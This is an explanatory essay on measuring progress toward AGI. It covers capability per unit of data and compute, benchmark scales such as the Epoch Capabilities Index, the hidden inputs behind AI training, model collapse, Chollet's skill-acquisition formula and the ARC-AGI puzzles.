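# Measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence: capability per unit of data and compute, and model collapse as a test

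## What the two tests are meant to tell apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose mental abilities are as broad as a person's. Researchers have no agreed test for it, so claims of progress toward AGI rest mostly on new systems answering more questions correctly than old ones. A new system may score higher because it learns more from the same material, or because its developers gave it more text, computing power and hand-written examples without changing how it learns. The second kind of improvement is called brute-force scaling.

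Whether progress comes from scaling or from better learning methods matters for judging how close AGI is. Gains from scaling last only as long as someone can pay for more data and compute, and they may not extend to tasks the added data didn't cover. A better learning method could help with tasks that nobody prepared the system for. Researchers have proposed two kinds of test that might distinguish these sources of progress. One measures capability per unit of data and compute. The other involves training a system on its own outputs to see whether it gets worse or better.

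### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word. The model calculates these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The parameters are random at the start of training, so the model's first predictions are random too.

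Developers then run text through the model and compare its prediction at each position with the token that came next. The loss measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text. If the model gave the right token a probability of 10%, the loss at that position is 2.30. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 90% it is 0.11. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, and it grows with the number of parameters and tokens.

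More training usually follows. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The finished model uses inference compute, the operations it performs to answer, and can use a great deal if it reasons at length or tries many times.

Researchers have found that when they keep the training method fixed and increase parameters, text and compute together, the loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve, called a scaling law. The curve flattens because each increase removes only a share of the remaining avoidable loss. In a hypothetical case, the first tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of that loss, and the next removes a fifth of what is left. A developer with no new ideas can therefore still train a better model next year by spending more. A better method produces a different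 curve, which reaches the same loss with less text or compute. Each released model is only one point, so nobody can tell from it alone whether it lies further along the old curve or on a new one.

Training data can also be synthetic, meaning that a model wrote it. An example is a set of worked solutions to thousands of made-up exercises. Developers use synthetic data where human text is scarce or where they want to train a particular skill. It makes capability per unit of data harder to measure, because a million tokens from a model may contain very little that the model did not already have, unless something else, such as a program that checks the solutions, has separated the good ones from the bad.

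### A benchmark that lasted fourteen months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard, original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on its top level, Tier 4, rose from about 5% when the level opened in July 2025 to nearly perfect little over a year later. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, each doing a few weeks of research and reducing the result to an answer that a program can check. When the level opened, Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) recalled that remark in September 2026, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had just solved the last unsolved problem, and Epoch declared the level saturated, meaning that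 its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

Successive models scored higher on FrontierMath Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which compared high-effort runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 97.6% for Astra.

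Some of that climb comes from changes to the test rather than to the models. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The 38% and the 88% therefore come from different versions of the test, and some of the earlier failures may have been due to errors in the answer key.

Effort at the time of answering accounts for another part, which can be large. Epoch lets a model use up to a million tokens on one problem, and OpenAI reports the best score its model reached at any effort setting. Retrying also helps. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight across both, though it had learned nothing in between. But for Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and found that the share of problems solved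 at least once was levelling off below 50%. He guessed that endless retries with every model of the time would stay under 70%. Fable 5 later scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, which make up most of FrontierMath. Even allowing for the corrected problems, retries alone are unlikely to explain that score, so something in training probably changed.

Outsiders cannot see what changed in training. OpenAI credits Astra to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does not say how much each contributed. More practice may be one explanation. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes much of the improvement to companies training their models on mathematics. Leaked answers are a less likely explanation. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the original Tier 4, yet GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those 28, against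 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. The gap proves little with so few problems, but leaked answers would tend to produce the opposite gap.

Crediting a new result to a better model requires a control. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* makes this point about a different result, an unreleased OpenAI model's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. To show that the new model was more capable, OpenAI would have had to show that older ones could not do the same with more searching or better prompts. A mathematician soon got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, to reproduce the result. This is weaker evidence than a control run beforehand, because the answer was public by then, but it is enough to cast doubt on the inference that a new result means a better model.

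Some newer tests do report their costs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 open problems, with one attempt and $300 of inference per problem. Astra solved two, for roughly $20,000 in all, and the other four models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra's total rose to five and the spending to more than $220,000, about eleven times the money for two and a half times as many solutions. The extra attempts also varied the set-up, so the comparison does not cleanly measure the effect of spending more. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the budget was fixed because isolated successes on open problems do not amount to a systematic study of what AI can do.

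First Proof (2026), a project that has experts grade AI answers to research problems, reported in October 2026 that Astra alone solved 7 of 10 problems for $36. A more elaborate system built on Astra solved 9 for $1,888. In the previous round, OpenAI's model solved 5 problems for $117. If the two sets of problems were equally hard and prices track compute, Astra's improvement over that model cannot come from using more compute to answer, because Astra alone solved more problems at about a third of the cost. Spending more on training could still explain the improvement.

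Later results go beyond benchmarks, but the question is no easier to answer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves open whether such ability extends to fields far from mathematics and coding. The proof also took human work, and it is hard to say how much. At a Royal Society meeting that October, mathematicians complained about how little the laboratories disclose, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports their worry that secrecy may create an illusion of progress.

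### The two proposals

One proposal is to report capability relative to inputs. Suppose model A scores 40 on a test after 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and model B, a year later, scores 60 after 10²⁶. B used a hundred times the compute, so its higher score alone doesn't show whether its method is more efficient. That depends on how much compute A's method would have needed to reach 60. If it would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, the whole gain comes from scaling. If it would have needed 10²⁷, B's method needs a tenth of the compute, which is a compute-efficiency gain of 10. The same comparison with training tokens instead of operations gives a data-efficiency gain. Either comparison requires training A's method at larger sizes, which outsiders can seldom do, or extrapolating from its existing results.

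The other proposal tests what happens when a system learns from its own output. Developers train a model, have it write a large body of text, train a successor on that text, and repeat. This self-training loop is closed if no outside data or judgement enters after the first round. Model collapse is the loss of rare cases, of diversity and finally of accuracy over these rounds. The rationale for using collapse as a test is that a system that mostly reproduces the statistics of its data has nothing to gain from its own output, whereas a person alone with pencil and paper can work out things she did not already know. But even an excellent reasoner in a sealed room cannot find out what the weather is like outside, so a system that learns well may still fail in a closed loop because it lacks information.

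Comparisons of capability with inputs come from people who design benchmarks and people who track trends in computing. François Chollet, for example, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. The work on collapse comes from machine-learning researchers who wanted to know what would happen as model-written text filled the web. The computer scientist Hector Zenil has argued for going further and drawing conclusions about AGI from it. Comparing capability with inputs gives a factor, such as 10, while a collapse test shows whether a system improves or degrades over successive rounds. No agreed metric combines the two, so nobody has a rule for grading a method that needed a tenth of its predecessor's data but still collapsed when it had only its own outputs to learn from.

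### Breadth of performance or ability to learn

How much weight either test deserves depends on what one means by AGI. One view defines it by breadth, as a system that does well at the whole range of things people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this view, defining AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and depth of its mental skills. It divides general intelligence into ten domains worth 10 points each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

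Both scores are out of date. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and GPT-5 in August 2025, as part of the generation that solved 13% of Tier 4. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition gives total scores only for these two models.

The 30 points between the two models include 7 for reasoning about new problems, 6 for mathematics and 6 for hearing. The score doesn't account for the data and compute used to gain those points. GPT-5 would still score 57% if it had needed a thousand times as much data, or a thousandth as much. That is appropriate for measuring what a machine can do, but it means the score can't distinguish better learning from brute-force scaling. The domain closest to a test of learning is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep taking in new information, and both models score zero on it.

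On the rival view, AGI is mainly the ability to learn, and a long list of skills is weak evidence of it because developers can train for each one. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares the breadth definition with Chollet's and with a Google DeepMind scale that grades systems by depth and range of performance. He concludes that these are "three quantities", so more evidence about what a system can do will not make them agree. He also tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. A performance-based definition supported this claim, but the ten-domain test and the learning-efficiency view did not. He did all the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. His verdicts on particular systems may be out of date, but the disagreement between the definitions does not depend on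 them.

Someone judging a claim of progress would first ask what it counts as capability and what it counts as effort, including inference compute and human help. A claim that never states its inputs can be set aside at this step, at least as evidence of better learning. The next question is whether the tasks were unfamiliar to the system, since a high score on practised tasks is weak evidence of learning ability. After that come how much compute the older method would have needed for the same result, and then how much data, which is often harder to establish because laboratories rarely publish what they train on. Self-training comes later because it requires experiments that few claims of progress include. Those experiments start with the closed loop, then add real data, and then add an outside check such as a proof checker or the rules of a game, because each addition changes what a rise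 or fall in capability can mean.

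## Choosing the units of capability and of effort

Comparing capability with effort requires a number for each. Effort can be measured in natural units, such as operations, tokens, hours and dollars, though people often count only part of it. Capability has no such unit, so researchers usually use benchmark scores instead.

### Why benchmark points are not equal steps

Suppose a mathematics test has 60 arithmetic questions and 40 calculus questions. A model gains 60 points by mastering arithmetic and another 40 by then mastering calculus. The first step looks bigger only because the designer wrote more arithmetic questions. With 20 arithmetic questions and 80 calculus questions, the second step would be four times the size of the first. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but with different gaps between their scores.

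Critics of benchmarks call this the y-axis problem, after the vertical axis of charts that plot scores against time. Claims that progress is speeding up, or that one jump was larger than another, require an axis with equal steps, on which one more point always means the same amount of extra ability. Saying that one model is 10% better than another also requires a true zero. Calendar years have equal steps, but the year 2000 isn't twice as late as the year 1000, because the calendar's starting point is arbitrary. Training compute has both. Benchmark scores have neither when people use them to measure ability, and a score of zero may only mean that every question was too hard.

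Averaging many tests doesn't help much. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several benchmarks. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when the company replaced three older tests with new ones. The models had not become worse. The Decoder later reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for a few percent more performance. The doubling in cost has a clear meaning, but the size of the performance gain depends on which tests are in the index.

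The choice of unit can even change the shape of progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models on a common scale and found that the best ones improved linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. They also fitted a formula that converts these units into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. By that formula, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6. The same models therefore improve linearly on one scale and exponentially on the other, and neither scale is a more direct measure of ability.

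### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The common scale in that work became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date. Its main purpose is to compare models that never took the same tests. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

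score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that has the same difficulty but a steeper slope. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises 20 points on WeirdML, from 39% to 59%, and 47 points on ARC-AGI, from 25% to 72%.

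A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method depends on some models having taken more than one benchmark. If several models do well on an old benchmark and badly on a new one, the new one must be harder, and the program can then place a model that took only the new one on the same scale. The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

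The index is good for ranking models over long periods. According to Epoch AI (2025), it can compare the best models with ones that used 100,000 times less training compute. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162, a gap far larger than the uncertainty in either score. The index is less useful for ranking models with similar scores. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159 to 166 and GPT-5.5 Pro's from 159 to 165, so we can't tell from the table which is more capable.

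Ratios of ECI scores are meaningless because they depend on where the scale's zero is set. GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, before Epoch moved the zero, the same two models scored 2.65 and 1.81, a difference of 46%.

Differences between scores are harder to judge. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on it, but this equality comes from the formula. Under the formula, a rise from 50% to 73% on any benchmark counts as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. Another S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, might fit the scores about as well, and it would equate the first rise with one from 89% to 97%. The choice of curve hardly affects the broad trend, but it matters more for a claim that one release was a bigger jump than the last.

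The mix of tests is probably a bigger problem. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. But benchmark designers were also writing more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning in those years. The new models do well on such tests, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from the change in tests. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. The statistical evidence is also weak. When Ho and colleagues ran their method for detecting a speed-up on simulated data that contained none, it found one 38% of the time on average.

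A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, which raises the index without raising ability elsewhere.

### What to count as effort

The ECI doesn't measure effort, so it can't separate better learning from brute-force scaling. Meta's LLaMA-7B scores 96, and LLaMA-65B, trained with the same recipe but about nine times as many parameters, scores 110. Scaling alone raised the score by 14 points, as much as the best models have gained per year since September 2024.

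**Training compute** is the usual measure of effort. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Published figures normally cover only the final training run, not the smaller experiments that led to it.

Training data needs two figures, the number of unique tokens and the total number processed, because developers often run the same text through a model more than once. If a model trains on a trillion unique tokens four times, its compute corresponds to four trillion tokens. Calculating compute from the unique tokens alone would give a quarter of the true amount, while reporting four trillion tokens as the size of the dataset would make the method seem to need more data than it does.

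**Reinforcement learning** adds compute that doesn't appear in either figure. A model with 100 billion parameters that practised on a million problems, making 64 attempts at each and writing 10,000 tokens per attempt, would generate 640 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the attempts alone would use about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, before any training on the results. If we count only the initial training on text as effort, the gains from this practice look like an improvement in method that took no extra compute.

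In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write that all major general-purpose models now use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. They take this as a sign that cleverer techniques are still to be found. They may be right, but that depends on how much compute the newer models used for reinforcement learning and for answering questions. A developer can increase both without enlarging the initial training run.

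Synthetic data takes compute to produce. If a developer has a model write ten solutions to each exercise and keeps only the best one, the model generates ten million tokens for every million that enter the training set. Counting only the tokens the developer kept leaves out most of that compute.

**Human labelling** includes experts writing example answers, ranking outputs and building the programs that grade a model during training. FLOP doesn't measure this work. A system that appears to learn a skill from a few thousand examples may have needed specialists to spend months choosing and correcting them. The natural unit is hours of work, broken down by expertise if possible.

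**Inference compute** can change a score without further training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at its highest effort setting, which takes 22 minutes and costs $6.24 per task. It scores 43 at its lowest, which takes under 4 minutes and costs $1.42 per task. Comparing one developer's low setting with another's high setting could easily reverse a ranking. The ECI may have this problem too, since Aigazine, a news site, reports that Epoch now uses each model's best result across all settings.

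The choice of unit also affects comparisons of effort. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Opus 4.6 needed about 58 million output tokens to complete the index, twice as many as its predecessor, while GPT-5.2 needed 130 million. GPT-5.2 therefore used more than twice as many tokens as Opus 4.6, but it cost slightly less, at $2,304 against $2,486. Neither figure measures compute, because a larger model uses more operations per token and prices include any profit the company makes.

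**Distillation**, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can hide more effort than any of these. The small model picks up some of the larger one's abilities with little compute of its own. If the large model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the small one 10²³, the small model's own figure leaves out about 99% of the compute behind it. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of progress in training methods for this reason.

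Microsoft's phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and an ECI of 117. Meta's Llama 2-70B has roughly the same ECI, 114, with 18 times as many parameters. Microsoft trained phi-3-mini partly on text written by other language models, so some of its apparent efficiency may come from the effort that went into those models, and some from better choices of data.

How much of the larger model's compute to include depends on the question. Someone asking what it takes to create an ability from scratch should include all of it. A developer who already has the large model may care only about the extra compute needed to make a small one. But a low figure for that extra compute is not evidence that the small model learns efficiently from raw data.

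### Why points per FLOP fails

Dividing capability by effort gives misleading results even when every input is counted. Suppose model A scores 50 on a test after 10²³ FLOP of training, and model B scores 80 after 10²⁵. A gets 5 × 10⁻²² points per FLOP and B gets 8 × 10⁻²⁴, so A appears 62.5 times as efficient. If the test is multiple choice with four options per question, a program that guesses at random scores about 25. If that program uses 1,000 operations, it appears 5 × 10¹⁹ times as efficient as A.

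Subtracting the 25 points for guessing gives a model that only guesses a score of zero, but the ratio still favours small models. A's ratio is still about 45 times B's, and a tiny model that scores 26 after 10²⁰ FLOP has a ratio 40 times A's. This happens because each tenfold increase in compute tends to raise the score by a similar amount, only a few points. A laboratory that kept scaling up the same method would therefore seem to get less efficient every year.

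If we divide the score by the number of tenfold steps in compute, the ranking depends on where the count starts. If it starts at 1 FLOP, A gets 50 / 23, or about 2.2 points per step, and B gets 80 / 25, or 3.2. If it starts at 10²¹ FLOP, A has taken two steps and B four, so the ranking reverses, with A at 25 points per step and B at 20.

### Holding one side fixed

The ratio fails because it compares models that differ in both capability and effort. Researchers can instead hold capability constant and compare the inputs each method needs to reach it, or hold the inputs constant and compare the capability each method achieves.

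For models A and B, either repair requires knowing how A's method improves with more compute. The table shows three possibilities.

| Points A's method gains from ten times the compute | Its score at 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute it needs to score 80 | B's compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 |
| 10 | 70 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 |
| 5 | 60 | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10,000 |

The two published scores are the same in every row, so they can't show which is right.

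Fixing the capability lets researchers compare two methods on a test whose points are not equal steps, as long as both methods reach the same level. The result is a ratio of two amounts of compute, which do have equal steps and a true zero. The y-axis problem returns if researchers extrapolate the older method's scores, as in the table, instead of using that method to train larger models. The ratio may also depend on the level chosen, because some improvements help large models more than small ones.

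Fixing the inputs is often easier. Each method gets the same data, compute or money, and their scores are compared. Epoch AI did this for inference when it allowed $300 per problem on FrontierMath Erdős. The test shows which method does better at that budget, but the difference is measured in points, so the y-axis problem fully applies. The better method might also change at a larger budget.

Ho and colleagues estimated both quantities from one formula, C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain from scaling and b is the quality of the method. They found that better methods added about 0.3 units of capability a year at fixed compute. Equivalently, better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50 times. Most of that uncertainty comes from k, which plays the same role as the first column of the table.

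Compute-efficiency and data-efficiency gains are both measured at a fixed level of capability. Self-training experiments instead fix the amount of outside data, which is zero in a closed loop, and track capability from round to round as total compute grows. ARC-AGI reports both scores and cost per task, so readers can compare systems at a fixed score or a fixed cost.

Prices allow a similar comparison for finished models. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score of 53, at $3.26 and $7.63 per task. Scores are only comparable within one edition of the index, since Artificial Analysis has also listed Astra at 57 for the same effort setting. The scores don't have to match if one model scores higher and also takes less time. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored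 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Those times come from OpenAI's own simulations, but if they are right, Astra does better on both measures, though its training could still have taken far more compute.

### Inputs that laboratories keep secret

Outsiders could once calculate training compute from published figures. OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and details of its data when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and it hasn't disclosed Astra's parameter count either. Anthropic and Google also generally keep these figures secret for their largest models. The amounts of reinforcement learning, synthetic data and human labelling are even harder to find, and developers don't always say whether a small model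 learned from a larger one.

Outsiders therefore have to estimate. Epoch AI keeps a database of estimates of models' compute, parameters and data and, according to its *Changelog*, grades their reliability by 90% confidence intervals. One way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of time they were doing useful work. Any error in the estimate changes the efficiency gain by the same factor. If B in the middle row of the table really used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its gain is about 3 instead of 10.

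Leaving reinforcement learning and synthetic data out of an estimate of effort biases the result, because newer models tend to use more of both than older ones. The estimate then misses more of the effort behind newer models, which makes learning methods seem to have improved more than they have. Averaging over many models might cancel random errors, but it doesn't remove this bias.

Secrecy also limits which models researchers can study. Ho and colleagues had enough data to measure the effect of scaling in only three families of models, all from Meta's LLaMA series. They had to assume that the same relationship held for other laboratories' models. Outsiders can still observe a finished model's price and speed, but these reflect the cost of using it, which a developer can lower by spending more on training.

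## Testing how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar task

Efficiency also matters when a finished system is given a task it has never seen. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns such tasks. In one of his examples, a person who plays chess well must have learned to, and the ability that let her learn chess would have helped her learn many other things. A chess program may play well because programmers wrote good play into it, or because it practiced on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Its chess rating is therefore poor evidence of how well it would learn anything else.

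Chollet identifies two sources of a system's skill at a task: priors, which are what it knows about the task before it starts learning, and experience, which is what it can then learn from the task. With unlimited amounts of either, developers can give a system as much skill as they like. He concludes that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills across a wide range of tasks. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill at unfamiliar tasks a system gains relative to its priors and experience.

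### The formula

Chollet separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces, which is a fixed set of instructions for handling a task. The learner builds this program by working through a series of situations from the task and getting feedback on its responses. In machine learning, the training procedure is the learner and the trained network is the skill program. The program's skill is its average score on new situations.

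Chollet measures knowledge using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of bits. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list would reproduce them. Algorithmic complexity can also measure how close two programs are. If a few extra instructions turn one into the other, the first already contains most of the second.

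The formula has five main ingredients. Three of them (priors, experience and generalization difficulty) are fractions of the length of the shortest program that performs the task at the required skill level.

- **Scope** is the set of tasks over which the measure averages. A system has no intelligence score in general, only one for a given scope.
- **Curriculum (C)** is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training.
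- **Priors (P)** are the part of the solution that the system contains before training.
- **Experience (E)** is the relevant information that was new to the system at each step of training, added up over all the steps. If the system fails to absorb something and meets it again, it counts again.
- **Generalization difficulty (GD)** is the part of the solution still missing from the initial system and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training, taken together.

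A task has zero generalization difficulty when the simplest rule that fits the training examples is also good enough for the test. Chollet's example of a task where that rule fails is labelling points on a line. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, and the simplest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero". The test point −0.1 is also true, so this rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

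The formula, for reaching a set level of skill, is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the required skill and ω is the value the evaluator places on achieving it. The sum runs over the curricula that enable the system to reach that skill, each weighted by its probability p(C). A system that reaches the skill only half the time therefore earns about half the score.

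Suppose two learners face the same task, whose solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 of those bits, and the training examples contain the other 800. The simplest program that fits the examples captures only 400 of the 800, so GD is 0.4. The fast learner absorbs everything on the first pass, so its experience is 0.8. The slow learner absorbs half of what it lacks on each pass, so the examples contain 800 bits that are new to it on the first pass, 400 on the second and 200 on the third. After ten passes it has nearly the whole solution, but these counts add up to about 1,600 bits, so its experience is 1.6. The table sets ω and θ to 1 and adds a third learner, which absorbs information as quickly as the fast one but starts with 900 bits of the solution built in.

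| Learner | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Fast, with most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three end up with the same skill, so an ordinary benchmark couldn't tell them apart. The slow learner loses points because it needed more experience. The third learner's priors and experience add up to 1, the same as the fast learner's, but it had almost nothing left to work out. (The example assumes that the simplest program fitting the examples supplies half of its missing 100 bits.)

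The formula measures how much information a learner needs, but not how much computation it uses. A learner that computes for a year on each example gets the same score as an otherwise identical one that computes for a second. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added, but he left them out because he thought information was the most useful to measure at the time. A system could therefore improve its score just by using much more compute, as long as it needed no more information about the task.

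### Why nobody can calculate the score

No program can compute algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, in general. Finding that shortest program would mean running the shorter candidates to see what they print, but some never stop, and no general method can identify which ones. The combined length of a compressed file and its decompressor gives an upper limit, since together they reproduce the original, but the shortest program could be much shorter. For a real task such as diagnosing a patient, nobody has the shortest program, so there is nothing to measure the priors against.

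Priors are especially hard to measure in language models. A model trains on trillions of tokens before it takes a test, and any relevant knowledge it retains counts as priors. Outsiders don't know what was in the training text, and they can't work out how much of a solution the model already has by inspecting its parameters. A model that solves a strange puzzle from three examples may be learning very efficiently or may have practised on thousands of similar puzzles. Chollet recommended that systems not take a test if they have more extensive priors than it assumes. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude every large language model from a test that assumes only what people know at birth.

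Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, tried to replace the parts that nobody can calculate. In their test, a system reads a task in English, such as searching the web and saving the results to a file, and writes a program by connecting ready-made blocks into a diagram. A scoring function compares the diagram with a reference solution without running either one. They use the same method to measure generalization difficulty, counting a task as more novel the less its program resembles the nearest ones in the training set. Their score, the g-index, combines performance, difficulty and the number of examples the system needed. It is meant to stop developers from reaching a high score simply by training with unlimited data and compute.

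The g-index is computable because it covers much less. The block diagrams make loops and recursion difficult, which rules out many ordinary programs. A correct program can also lose points for looking different from the reference, although this is less common because the restricted language leaves few ways to do each task. Calculating a task's distance from the training set requires access to that set. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues had access for the models they trained on their own examples, but outsiders don't have the text used to train a commercial model.

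### Puzzles that hold priors and experience fixed

Chollet designed a test that keeps priors and experience roughly constant, so that the score alone would reflect learning efficiency. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, contained 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another to extend a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle.

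Each puzzle gives only about three examples, which limits experience. To limit priors, the puzzles avoid language and school knowledge. They rely on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of assumptions people may be born with, such as that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals. It also includes small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them, and made most of the puzzles by hand. If a program had generated them all, a developer could have worked out that program and used it to solve every puzzle.

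A high score could still come from something other than efficient learning. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of useful operations that people had written by hand. The best result in the 2024 competition was 53.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks and which Chollet co-founded. By then the leading method was test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on a puzzle's own examples before the model answers.

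ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but puzzles that require longer chains of reasoning. The foundation tested it on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable. A puzzle takes people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. It used a model with only 4 billion parameters, synthetic data and test-time training.

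The foundation reports the cost because a system that tries thousands of candidate answers might score as well as one that finds the rule quickly. Its charts plot score against cost, with a line joining one model's results at different amounts of reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, these lines typically flatten, so extra reasoning improves the score less and less. The reported cost doesn't include any practice on similar puzzles during training.

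The main objection to the first two versions of the test is that models can practise for them. Chollet chose puzzles that he thought would be hard to generate automatically, but newer models can write puzzles themselves. A developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a private test puzzle may be very similar to one the model has already practised.

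The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, intentionally or not. Its evidence is a transcript of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think working on a puzzle. The prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the benchmark uses for those numbers. The model's training data almost certainly included the format. How much the model was trained on such puzzles is unknown, so the transcript is much weaker evidence that this training explains its score.

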